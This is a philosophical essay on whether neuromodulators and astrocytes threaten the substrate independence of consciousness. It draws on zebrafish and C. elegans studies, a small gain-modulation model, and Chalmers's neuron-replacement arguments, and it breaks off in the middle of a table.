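# Do neuromodulators and glia threaten the substrate independence of consciousness?

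## What neuromodulators and glia add, and what substrate independence claims

Substrate independence is the thesis that any material with the right organisation would have the same conscious experience. If it is true, a system made of silicon chips could feel what a person feels, provided its parts affected one another in the right pattern. Some critics of the thesis argue from the biology of the brain, particularly neuromodulators and glia. Neuromodulators are signalling chemicals, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, that change how neurons respond, often over seconds or longer. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. The most relevant glia here are astrocytes, which sense and release signalling chemicals. Both neuromodulators and astrocytes can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring.

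The simplest picture of the brain leaves out both neuromodulators and glia. It contains only neurons and the weighted synapses that join them. Each neuron multiplies each input by the strength of the synapse it came through, adds up the results, and fires a spike (a brief electrical pulse) if the total is high enough. If this picture were right, anyone with the wiring diagram, the weights and the incoming signals could work out what the brain would do next. The picture assumes that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition, an assumption that Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) discuss as the "Neuron Doctrine" in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to machine consciousness. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Thagard complained that almost all computational models of the mind leave out chemistry.

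The picture does fit fast synapses well. There, the signal stays between two cells. A spike opens calcium channels at the end of the sending neuron, and the calcium makes small packets of transmitter, called vesicles, empty into a gap tens of nanometres wide. On the far side, the transmitter binds to ionotropic receptors, which are ion channels that open when the right molecule attaches. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) puts the whole process at about a millisecond.

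### What a neuromodulator does to a neuron

Neuromodulators mostly bind to another kind of receptor, the G-protein-coupled receptor, which has no ion channel of its own. When dopamine attaches to one, the receptor activates a protein inside the cell. That protein splits, and the pieces influence enzymes and ion channels. Tsuboi, Nagai and colleagues (2024), in *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions*, attribute the slow onset and long duration of modulation to these extra steps.

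A neuromodulator usually changes how a neuron responds to its other inputs rather than making it fire directly. The neuron may become easier or harder to excite, and its output may rise more or less steeply as its input grows (its gain). Its synapses may release transmitter more or less readily, or change strength more or less readily with use (their plasticity). According to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a modulator can even switch a neuron from silence to steady firing or bursts, which is likely to alter the whole circuit around it.

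The direction of the change depends on the receptor as well as the chemical. Dopamine at D1-type receptors raises the level of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside the cell, which can strengthen excitatory signals. Dopamine at D2-type receptors lowers cyclic AMP, which can weaken those signals.

The rule about spikes has exceptions. One serotonin receptor is an ordinary ion channel, and some neurons in the hippocampus respond through it within a few milliseconds. In the striatum, a deep region involved in movement and reward, acetylcholine from local neurons makes the axons of dopamine neurons fire spikes of their own. The word "neuromodulator" therefore describes how certain chemicals usually act, though some also act in other ways.

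### Signals that spread

Many neuromodulators also travel differently, by volume transmission. Axons release them from small swellings, most of which have no partner cell pressed against them. The chemical spreads through the fluid between cells and acts on whatever suitable receptors it reaches. For dopamine, Özçete and colleagues cite a recent reconstruction in which only about 1% of the swellings had synaptic contacts.

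The distance the signal travels varies widely. Dopamine leaves its vesicle at a concentration of hundreds of millimolar and probably falls a millionfold or more, to nanomolar levels, within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. In the parietal cortex, the average distance from a serotonin swelling to a serotonin receptor is about 8 micrometres. For neuropeptides, a large family of small protein-like modulators, the releasing axons and the matching receptors can be millimetres apart.

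Even a few micrometres of diffusion can greatly change how many neurons a neuromodulator reaches. In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) added neuromodulator release to a simulation of 163,528 cells in the rat's sensory cortex. One fibre targeted about 300 neurons on average when acetylcholine acted only across synapses, and about 7,100 when it spread through a sphere of 5 micrometres around each release site. Nobody yet knows which figure is more accurate. Published estimates of the share of acetylcholine-releasing swellings that form synapses in rodent neocortex range from 14% to 66%. The simulation matched recordings better with synaptic release, or with only weak volume transmission.

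The speed of volume transmission varies, partly because a molecule that has to drift a long way takes longer than one that meets a receptor nearby. *Understanding electrical and chemical transmission in the brain* reports delays that are often seconds to minutes. But in brain slices, D2 receptors begin to respond to released dopamine within tens of milliseconds, and in the striatum, dopamine release follows the stimulation of acetylcholine axons by only about 10 milliseconds. These fast responses are evidence against picturing neuromodulators as a bath in which the brain sits. Özçete and colleagues think the steady background level of dopamine, about 2 nanomolar, is probably an artefact of instruments that average many small, sharp releases over a large volume and a long time.

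### Astrocytes

Astrocytes signal mainly through rises in their internal calcium, rather than by firing spikes. A rise may stay in one fine branch or spread through the whole astrocyte and on to its neighbours. *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* (Cheli, Angeliu and Paez, 2026) reviews the triggers for these rises, which include glutamate, ATP, acetylcholine and noradrenaline. Calcium signals help control what the astrocyte releases, including ATP, D-serine, glycine and GABA, all of which can act on neurons. One astrocyte's branches reach around 100,000 synapses.

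The clearest evidence that this matters to circuits concerns noradrenaline. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noradrenaline weakens synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus by acting through a receptor on astrocytes. Deleting that receptor from neurons didn't change the effect, but deleting it from astrocytes eliminated it. The accepted view had been that noradrenaline alters synapses by binding to receptors on neurons.

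They then found that noradrenaline raises calcium in the astrocyte and ATP builds up outside the cells. Enzymes break the ATP down to adenosine, which binds to the sending side of the synapse and makes it less likely to release transmitter. When the researchers destroyed the adenosine or blocked its receptor, noradrenaline had no effect. When they used light to activate the tissue's own noradrenaline fibres, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

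That result comes from one type of synapse in a dish, and noradrenaline may not work this way everywhere. But a companion study found much the same chain in living animals. A larval zebrafish eventually gives up if its swimming gets it nowhere. Janelia's *On the sidelines no more* (2025) reports that noradrenaline drives up calcium in the fish's astrocytes, ATP appears outside the cells and turns into adenosine, and the adenosine acts on neurons that stop the swimming. Blocking the adenosine receptors suppressed the giving up. Alex Chen, who led the work, concluded that a map of the connections between neurons has to be combined with an understanding of "biochemical computations". His wording shows that someone impressed by the chemistry can still think of it as computation.

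### State variables and parameters

Modellers have a standard way of handling influences like these. A state variable is a quantity that changes as a system runs and helps to determine what it does next. A neuron's voltage is one. A parameter is a quantity that stays fixed while the system's equations run. Let *x* stand for the fast quantities in a circuit, such as voltages, and *c* for the concentration of some chemical outside the cells:

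d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *c*)

d*c*/d*t* = ε *g*(*x*, *c*)

Here *f* and *g* are rules for how each quantity changes, and ε is a small number, so *c* changes slowly. Over a few milliseconds *c* hardly changes, so a modeller can set ε to zero and treat *c* as a constant, or parameter, in the first equation. Over a minute *c* does change, partly because of the circuit's own activity, so the modeller has to treat it as a state variable. Whether the same chemical is a parameter or a state variable therefore depends on the timescale being modelled.

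*The Na+/K+-ATPase generically enables deterministic bursting in class I neurons* does this with the potassium outside a neuron. It treats potassium as a constant when analyzing single spikes, but as a variable when analyzing bursts, which come and go more slowly. The bursting rhythm depends on the interaction between the slow potassium and the fast spikes. In *Parametric dynamic causal modelling*, Jafarian and Zeidman (2020) start with parameters such as synaptic strength and give them slow dynamics to model a brain's transition into a seizure. Models of whole brain regions often use a simpler method. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025) describes how changes in gain and background input can stand in for neuromodulators that the model does not represent.

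Potassium is not a neuromodulator, but the two equations have the same form whichever chemical *c* is. Dopamine concentration averaged over a large region might be treated as a parameter for a short time, but the concentration within a micrometre of a release site could not, because it rises and falls within milliseconds.

### What the philosophical theses say

Whether a description of this kind could capture everything that matters to experience is a philosophical question. Here, a system is conscious, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is when someone feels pain or sees red.

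A system's functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among its inputs, internal states and outputs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives a simple example. Suppose that, in an abstract theory, one state leads to a second with probability 0.73, given a third. If three states of a man's brain are related in this way, and the rest of his brain states also match the theory, then his brain realises the organisation the theory describes, as does any other device whose states match.

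Functionalism is the view that a system's functional organisation determines its mental states. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and leads to distress, crying out and attempts to get relief. That causal job is the role, and the physical mechanism that does it is the realiser. Computational functionalism makes the more specific claim that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness.

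Multiple realisability is the possibility that physically different systems have the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against the view that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain. If pain were a single physical-chemical state, that state would have to occur in all of their brains when they hurt, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam allowed that evolution might have produced the same state repeatedly, but he called this "certainly an ambitious hypothesis". He thought it more likely that pain has different physical correlates in different animals, in which case it cannot be identical to any one of them.

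Putnam's animals are better evidence about anatomy than about chemistry, because very different brains can evidently share some of their signalling chemistry. Leeches have neurons that use serotonin, and Chen believes the astrocyte pathway is common to flies, fish and mammals. A critic can therefore accept that an octopus feels pain despite its different brain and still hold that pain requires certain molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* also mentions imaginary cases from this literature, such as silicon androids and Martians full of green slime. These would have different chemistry, but whether they would feel anything is the point in dispute.

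Substrate independence is a stronger claim than multiple realisability. Multiple realisability is true if just two physically different systems share a mental state, but substrate independence requires that any system with the right organisation would have that state, whatever it is made of.

Someone can accept one of these theses and reject another, though they are easily confused. Campero and colleagues point out that someone can hold that consciousness is computational and still deny that any digital computer could have it, because they think the computation must be analog, working with continuously varying quantities instead of discrete symbols. That person is a computational functionalist, and can also accept substrate independence for any material that can carry the continuous quantities. Someone else might reject computational functionalism and still allow that a digital machine could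 be conscious if its hardware met some further, non-computational condition. Even a dualist, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical, can believe that the right organisation always brings experience with it as a matter of natural law. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that this could be so.

This leaves open what the "right" organisation is, and in particular how finely we have to describe the system (its grain), from gross behaviour down to single molecules. The same difficulty comes up when philosophers imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts.

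### The question

Both sides of this debate can accept that neuromodulators and astrocytes affect experience. Cocaine, for example, changes how people feel by blocking the molecular pumps that carry dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline back into cells. The dispute is over whether these chemicals and cells matter only through what they do. Suppose another mechanism replaced dopamine in a brain and had all the same effects on everything else, at the same times and places. If substrate independence is true, the person's experience would stay the same. A critic who denies this has to name something about dopamine, beyond its causal role, that makes the difference.

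The claim that neurochemistry matters does not by itself threaten substrate independence. Campero and colleagues show that it could mean that the brain's physical make-up is essential, that the process has to be analog, that the computation is too complex for a digital machine to finish in a reasonable time, or only that anyone copying the brain's algorithm must include the chemistry. A believer in substrate independence can accept the last of these without weakening their position.

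The more serious objections appeal to particular properties. Some critics point to chemical identity, arguing that dopamine itself is required and a substitute with the same effects would not do. Others point to concentration, which seems to vary continuously in the tissue, while a digital computer moves between discrete values. Still others point to physical diffusion, because molecules spread through a region of the brain and reach many cells along the way, while numbers in a computer's memory do not.

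## The functionalist reply that extra variables only enlarge the model

In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2001) briefly answered the argument from neurochemistry. He accepted that the chemistry matters and argued that this supports functionalism.

Dennett distinguished functionalism from a set of bets about how much detail a theory of the mind can ignore, though people often confuse the two. He summarized functionalism as "Matter matters only because of what matter can do" and thought that nearly all science takes this for granted. A cannonball's path, for example, depends on its mass and density, regardless of whether iron, copper or gold supplies them. Early cognitive scientists bet that they could skip neuroanatomy and chemistry and study the brain's "software", much as economists study money without learning the metallurgy of coins. Dennett admitted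 that they had lost many of these bets, because the geometry of the connections, the location of neuromodulators and the fine timing of spikes all turned out to matter.

But he denied that this weakened functionalism. Researchers now think that neuromodulators matter because they found that these chemicals change how neurons respond, and so change what the brain computes. That is a functional reason to include them in a model. Nobody would tell modellers to include a chemical that changed nothing in the brain.

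This explains convincingly why scientists put chemicals into their models, but it is less convincing about experience. An experiment on a chemical can only reveal the chemical's effects, so it can only provide functional reasons for including the chemical. A critic who thinks that dopamine adds something to experience beyond its effects would not expect an experiment to find it. Dennett answered that nobody has any reason to believe in such an addition. He compared the belief to that of a naive American who thinks that dollars have real value beyond what they can buy, while francs and yen are worth only their exchange rate. Economists cannot refute this belief, but they can explain why someone would hold it without supposing that it is true.

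David Chalmers defends a similar reply, though he and Dennett disagree deeply about what consciousness is. In his book *Reality+*, he imagines a perfect computer simulation of his own brain, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes at length in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*. The simulation includes every neuron and glial cell, all the electrochemical activity, the blood flow, and any other physical process that affects how the brain functions. Chalmers then talks only about neurons to keep things simple, but adds that his argument doesn't depend on this.

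### The argument in three premises

We can set out the reply like this:

1. Neuromodulators and glia affect experience only through the system's causal organisation.
2. A computer can compute that organisation as precisely as necessary.
3. Whatever has the same organisation has the same experience.

The intended conclusion is that a computer running the enlarged model would have the same experience as the brain.

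Strictly, this does not follow yet, because premise 2 is about computing an organisation and premise 3 is about having one. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, fills the gap by arguing that the parts of a running computer affect one another, so the computer has the brain's pattern of causes and does not merely describe it. Godfrey-Smith denies this because he thinks a computer could step from one represented value to the next without containing any version of the process that the values represent.

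Critics who appeal to chemical identity deny premise 1, and those who appeal to continuous concentration deny premise 2. The objection from diffusion is harder to place. If diffusion matters only because it determines which cells receive how much of a chemical and when, it is part of the causal organisation, and a computer can keep track of it. The critic therefore needs a stronger claim. They could argue that the physical spreading matters in its own right, which contradicts premise 1, or that numbers in a computer's memory do not have the right physical relations to one another, so the computer computes the organisation without having it. Thought experiments about replacing neurons one by one are mainly meant to support premise 3.

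The argument also depends mostly on premise 3, because premise 1 follows from it. If the same organisation always brings the same experience, then swapping one chemical for another cannot change the experience unless it changes the organisation. Anyone who doubts premise 1 will therefore not accept premise 3, so the argument will not convince a sceptic. But it does show how neuromodulators could change experience by changing the organisation, without threatening substrate independence.

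Substrate independence does not depend on premise 2. Even if no digital computer could track the brain's chemistry precisely enough, some non-digital device might still have the right organisation, and if premise 3 is true, it would have the experience. An objection to premise 2 could therefore rule out conscious digital computers without showing that substrate independence is false.

### A model with one unit

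A very small model is enough to show how a modulator can change what fixed wiring does, and what it means to enlarge a model to include one. Take a single unit that excites itself. Let *r* be its activity compared with some baseline, so that *r* can be negative, and let *g* be its gain. The unit's output is tanh(*g r*), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The activity moves towards the output:

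τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + tanh(*g r*)

Here τ is a short time, perhaps a hundredth of a second. The activity stops changing when *r* = tanh(*g r*).

The number of solutions depends on the gain. When *r* is close to zero, tanh(*g r*) is roughly *g r*, so the right-hand side is roughly (*g* − 1)*r*. At *g* = 0.5 this has the opposite sign to *r*, so any disturbance dies away and the unit returns to 0. At *g* = 2, zero is still a solution, but it is unstable. A small disturbance grows until the S-curve flattens out, and the unit settles near +0.96 or −0.96.

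At the higher gain, the unit has a memory. A brief upward push leaves it at +0.96 long after the push ends, and a brief downward push leaves it at −0.96. At the lower gain, neither push has a lasting effect. The wiring is the same in both cases, with one unit that has one connection to itself.

So far the gain is a parameter, as if someone outside the system had set a dial. In the brain, neural activity often controls the release of the modulator. Let *m* be the modulator's concentration, and suppose that the unit's activity releases it and that it clears over about ten seconds:

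*T* d*m*/d*t* = −*m* + *r*², with *T* = 10 seconds

*g* = 0.5 + 2*m*

Now that the modulator is a state variable, the unit can stay active after a long input but not after a short one, which it could not do at either fixed gain. If the unit starts with no activity and no modulator, and a strong outside input holds *r* close to 1, then after one second *m* has risen to about 0.1 and the gain to about 0.7. If the input stops then, the activity falls back to 0. If the input instead lasts six seconds, *m* reaches about 0.45 and the gain about 1.4. When the input stops, the unit stays active enough to keep releasing modulator, the gain continues to rise, and *r* settles near +0.98. The input has to last roughly four seconds for the activity to persist.

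No one could predict any of this from the wiring diagram alone, but a functionalist can account for it. The modulator's role is to build up with activity, clear over ten seconds and raise the gain. The equations don't specify whether a molecule, the charge on a capacitor or a stored number plays that role. When Thagard calls the brain a chemical as well as an electrical computer, a functionalist can take him to mean that chemicals play roles of this kind.

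However, the model doesn't support premise 3. Nobody thinks this unit feels anything, and the equations would be the same even if experience depended on what the modulator was made of.

### Fish that stop trying

Researchers have found slow variables like *m* in the brains of zebrafish larvae, some of them in glia. Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, put larvae in a virtual reality where the scenery normally moved past when they tried to swim. When the experimenters switched this off, swimming seemed to have no effect, and after tens of seconds of failure the fish became passive for about as long.

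Meanwhile, a microscope recorded most of the brain's neurons and most of its radial astrocytes, the fish's counterpart of mammalian astrocytes. Certain noradrenaline neurons responded specifically to failed swims. As failures accumulated, calcium built up in the radial astrocytes, which then suppressed swimming. The team tested the causal order by destroying some cells and artificially activating others. According to Janelia Research Campus, where Ahrens's team worked, fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time passive, while normal fish rarely paused.

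Calcium in the fish's astrocytes acts as a running count of recent failures, and it leads the fish to give up. A model with only neurons would lack this signal.

The 2019 experiments did not show how the astrocytes affect the neurons in turn. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* by tracing the chain of ATP and adenosine described earlier. They held each fish still in a gel, left its tail free, and projected moving stripes beneath it. In one condition, each swim shifted the stripes as if the fish had moved forward. In the other, swimming had no effect on the stripes.

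The fish first swam harder, then went passive for tens of seconds. The same noradrenaline neurons drive both phases, but through different receptors. A drug that blocks α1 receptors, and with them the astrocytes' calcium response, left the burst of effort intact but reduced the passivity (14 fish against 16 controls, p = 0.0006). A drug that blocks β receptors weakened the burst. A model that gave noradrenaline a single effect would get one of the two phases wrong.

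Because drugs like these can act on neurons as well as glia, the team also bred fish whose astrocytes made a protein that pumps calcium out of the cell. During futile swimming, less ATP appeared outside the cells of these fish, and they stayed passive for less time. In another test, the researchers silenced the neurons and activated the astrocytes directly, and ATP still rose.

The ATP has to become adenosine before it has its effect. Blocking the receptors for ATP did not prevent passivity, but blocking an enzyme that completes the conversion to adenosine reduced it, and so did blocking the A2B adenosine receptor. The neurons that suppress swimming still responded somewhat when caffeine blocked the adenosine receptors, so either the block was incomplete or there is another route.

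A model of this behaviour needs several new state variables. Let *c* be the calcium in the astrocytes, *a* the ATP outside the cells, and *d* the adenosine. A simple version of the last part of the chain would be:

d*a*/d*t* = *p*(*c*) − *k a*

d*d*/d*t* = *k a* − *q d*

Here *p*(*c*) is the rate at which astrocytes release ATP at calcium level *c*, *k* is how fast enzymes turn ATP into adenosine, and *q* is how fast adenosine disappears. Giving the fish the enzyme-blocking drug lowers *k*.

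Someone who only wanted to predict when a fish would stop swimming could perhaps replace the whole chain with a single counter that rises with each failure and slowly falls back. The counter would fit the swimming but could not predict what the drug does, because it leaves out the enzyme. So how detailed a model needs to be depends on its purpose. The fish experiments cannot show which model is detailed enough to preserve experience, because they measured swimming rather than experience.

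Calling the circuit a counter of failures would also be too narrow. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that activating the same noradrenaline neurons for a minute changed swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does.

Chen and colleagues compare the chain to feedforward inhibition, a common arrangement in which a signal excites a target directly and, after a delay, inhibits it indirectly. Synapses do this within milliseconds. Here noradrenaline excites the target quickly, and astrocytes and adenosine inhibit it over tens of seconds. The comparison suits functionalism because it seems to show one role with two different realisers, though the role is the same only if we describe it loosely enough to ignore a roughly ten-thousand-fold difference in speed.

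### Worms whose wiring does not predict their signals

The nematode worm *C. elegans* allows a more direct test of how well wiring predicts neural activity, because its wiring diagram is the most mature available. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the diagram with how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at a single neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded calcium activity in the other neurons of the head. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs. Of these, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a connection, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity by some route.

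They then built a simulation from the wiring diagram, stimulated its neurons, and compared the results with those from the real worms. Real responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones. But the overall fit was so poor that R², a standard measure of fit, was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers then adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to match the data. This helped somewhat, but the fit remained poor as long as they allowed no connections beyond those in the diagram.

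Some of the missing influence was chemical. The team repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein involved in releasing neuropeptides and monoamines (the family that includes dopamine and serotonin). The mutants' signals matched the wiring better than normal worms' signals did. In 53 pairs of neurons, the test found a connection in normal worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that these signals travel outside the wiring. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should not have responded according to the wiring diagram. Those responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. The signals that bypassed the wiring were about as fast as connections in general, and some took less than a second.

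This is good evidence that wiring alone is not enough, but chemistry may not explain all of the shortfall. The 53 pairs are about 4% of the connections the team found. Randi and colleagues regard that as a minimum, since many neurons may signal both through their wiring and by diffusing chemicals. But even in the mutants the wiring predicted responses badly, and some of the simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong. The engineered worms also crawled at most at about a fifth of normal speed, so their signals may differ from those of ordinary worms.

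To include the chemical signals, a modeller would have to add a second set of connections. Let *x*ᵢ be the activity of neuron *i*. A bare wiring model adds up the activity of the other neurons, each multiplied by the strength *w*ᵢⱼ of its synapse. The enlarged model has another sum:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ + Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ *c*ₖ

Here *c*ₖ is the concentration of the *k*th chemical near the neuron, and *s*ᵢₖ is how strongly the neuron responds to it. Each concentration needs its own equation for release and removal. The new term is a sum because the worm's peptides seem to act on neurons directly, as ordinary transmitters do. A chemical that changed the gain would enter the equation as a multiplier instead.

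Biologists already know roughly where the new terms go. *The multilayer connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016) used gene expression to infer which neurons could signal to which others through monoamines and neuropeptides. These links hardly overlap with the wired ones. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a draft map of the peptide links alone, which form a very dense network. But the 2016 map mostly lacks information on how strong each link is and whether it excites or inhibits, so a modeller would often have to guess the values of *s*ᵢₖ.

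Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from their recordings than from its anatomy. They used the recordings to derive a kernel for each connection, a formula that converts activity in one neuron into the expected activity of the other. A kernel is an almost purely functional description, because it doesn't specify whether the signal crossed a synapse or drifted through fluid. But the kernels varied between worms and between trials on the same pair of neurons, and the researchers suspect that neuromodulation is one cause. A model with a single fixed kernel for each pair would therefore leave out slow variables again.

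### How much detail is enough

A functionalist who takes these results seriously has to concede that models built only from spikes and synaptic weights may be inadequate, perhaps badly so. A machine that copied only a brain's wiring and synaptic strengths would not have the brain's organisation, so functionalism would give no grounds for attributing the brain's experience to it.

Nobody knows how much functional detail a simulation needs to preserve consciousness. Chalmers says that his real disagreement with Godfrey-Smith is over the level of abstraction that matters for consciousness, and his rule about what to simulate does not settle it. If a brain process takes a millisecond longer, or a few more ions cross a membrane, the brain already functions slightly differently. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, concludes that functional similarity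 comes in degrees, and that talk of a "perfect" functional duplicate in different hardware does not really make sense. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy and cannot rely on infinite precision, so a simulation only has to be as exact as the noise allows. That would limit how precisely we need to track each variable, but we would still need to know which variables to include.

Functionalism is the view that what things do is all that matters, so it was always going to accept discoveries about what a chemical does. When neuroscientists discover a new influence, the functionalist adds a variable to the model. This can look like cheating, because no such discovery could ever count against the view, but it is less of a trick than it seems, since the view implied this response from the start.

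But each addition makes substrate independence less interesting. Many devices could remember long pushes and forget short ones, but fewer could reproduce the rise and fall of several chemicals in a fish's hindbrain. If the organisation that matters includes how individual molecules bind, perhaps only a brain could have it. Substrate independence would then be true but nearly empty, because any material with the right organisation would have the experience, but only one kind of material could have that organisation. Godfrey-Smith treats substrate independence as a matter of degree for much this reason and thinks there is little of it, though he doesn't rule it out altogether. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), he puts the probability that a simulation could produce roughly humanlike experience at 10%.

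Extra variables also require more computing power. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a forum post, separates two claims. The first is that an atom-level simulation of a brain would have the brain's experience. The second is that a coarser simulation, running at normal speed on a computer small enough to fit on the Earth, would also have it. The discoveries about neuromodulators and glia don't affect the first claim, since an atom-level simulation already includes every molecule. They make the second harder to defend, because each new variable slows the simulation. The philosopher Ned Block, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, says that the slow spread of transmitters into the fluid between cells, for example, may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space.

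### One fact, several objections

Block's worry about speed differs greatly from the claim that only living tissue can feel, though both can start from the same biology. To distinguish such objections to digital consciousness, Campero and colleagues devised a taxonomy that classifies each one by level and by degree.

They adapt the levels from the neuroscientist David Marr. Level 1 is which outputs a system gives for which inputs. Level 2 is the algorithm, or method, the system uses to get from input to output. Level 3 is the physical structure that carries out the algorithm. Two programs that sort the same list by different methods are alike at level 1 but differ at level 2.

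The degrees rank objections by how much they would rule out if correct. A degree 1 objection counts against computational functionalism but leaves open whether a digital machine could be conscious. A degree 2 objection is that a digital machine faces serious practical obstacles to being conscious, and a degree 3 objection is that digital consciousness is impossible.

Four conclusions that people might draw from the importance of neurochemistry came up earlier. The taxonomy separates them, along with a fifth about speed:

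| Conclusion | Level | Degree | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the brain's algorithm has to include the chemistry | – | Not an objection | None |
| The computation has to run at the right speed | 2 | 1 | None, if timing is part of the organisation |
| The computation is too complex for a digital machine to finish in a reasonable time | 1 | 2 | Premise 2, in practice |
| The process has to be analog | 2 | 3 | Premise 2 |
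| Only the brain's own material has the right intrinsic nature | 3 | 3 | Premises 1 and 3 |

A functionalist can answer the point about speed by adopting a definition of computation that includes timing. Standard definitions count steps and ignore how long each step takes, so they do conflict with a requirement on speed. But the one-unit model already needs a definition that includes timing. If it ran at half speed while the world around it carried on as normal, it would no longer retain a six-second push that it retains at full speed.

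To conclude that the process has to be analog, the critic has to show that being analog matters in itself. Brains may use graded quantities only to carry out something that a digital machine could also do, in which case nothing follows about consciousness. The conclusion about intrinsic nature needs an even bigger claim, and Campero and colleagues doubt that most defenders of biological views accept it. They think it fits better with panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic feature of matter.

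The biology alone supports only the first conclusion. The finding that astrocytes track a fish's failures is compatible with all five, so anyone defending a stronger conclusion has to argue for it on other grounds.

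## Replacing neurons one by one, and how exact a copy must be

The functionalist reply rests mainly on the premise that any system that shares a conscious system's functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experience. Chalmers (1995) calls this organisational invariance, and gives the two best-known arguments for it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Both arguments imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, a few at a time. Chalmers means organisational invariance as a law of nature, and accepts that we can imagine it being false.

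Chalmers describes a system's organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines how the system tends to behave. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain probably does this.

### Fading qualia

Suppose that invariance is false, and that a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, called Robot, has his organisation but no experience. The first argument tries to show that this leads somewhere implausible:

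1. A chip can do everything that a neuron does to the rest of the brain, so surgeons could turn Chalmers into Robot one neuron at a time without changing his organisation.
2. Chalmers has vivid experience and Robot has none, so along the way experience either vanishes at a single step or fades.
3. It does not vanish at a single step.
4. It does not fade.
5. So Robot has experience after all.

If experience vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron could wipe out a whole field of vision, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers says that no known law of nature has jumps like this, and that any particular place for the jump would be arbitrary.

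Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, who is halfway between Chalmers and Robot. Chalmers is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe is at the same game, but he sees only a tepid pink and feels only a twinge. Because Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, he still says that the uniforms are bright and his head is throbbing. If judgement also depends on organisation, he believes this too. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks that conscious beings whose minds are working properly are never so badly wrong. Some blind people insist that they can see, but he replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

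In the philosopher John Searle's version of the operation, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, yet hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the patient's horror or his new belief.

### Dancing qualia

The first argument leaves open whether Robot's experience is the same as the original's. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. People with half-replaced brains might then see colours in between, without having to be badly wrong about what they experience.

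To rule this out, Chalmers considers the brains at 10% replaced, 20% replaced and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so at least two neighbouring brains must have experiences that differ enough for one person to notice. These brains differ physically in at most a tenth of their parts. The surgeons build the silicon circuit that makes the difference, install it beside the neurons it would replace, and add a switch between the two. Each time they flip it, the person's experience changes from red to blue or back. But the organisation is the same on both settings, so the person cannot remark on the change or form any new judgement about it, even while paying close attention. In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's case. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger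 of the two.

Chalmers adds that if experience depended on physical details beyond organisation, our qualia might already be changing without our noticing, because the molecules in a brain change constantly. This argument is weaker against someone who thinks that dopamine matters, because a brain that replaces one dopamine molecule with another still uses dopamine.

### What the replacement has to do

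Both arguments depend on a chip that can preserve a neuron's functional organisation. Chalmers gives each chip tiny transducers, which convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the chip's results back. When chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the surgeons remove the transducers between them and connect the chips digitally. Chalmers says only that the surgeons will replace glia too if they play a role.

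The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks that this greatly underestimates the job. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that brain cells do much more than pass on spikes. Combining her points with the biology described earlier gives a list like this:

| Process | What the replacement must take in | What it must release or change |
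|---|---|---|
| Fast synapses | Transmitter at each incoming synapse | Transmitter at each outgoing synapse |
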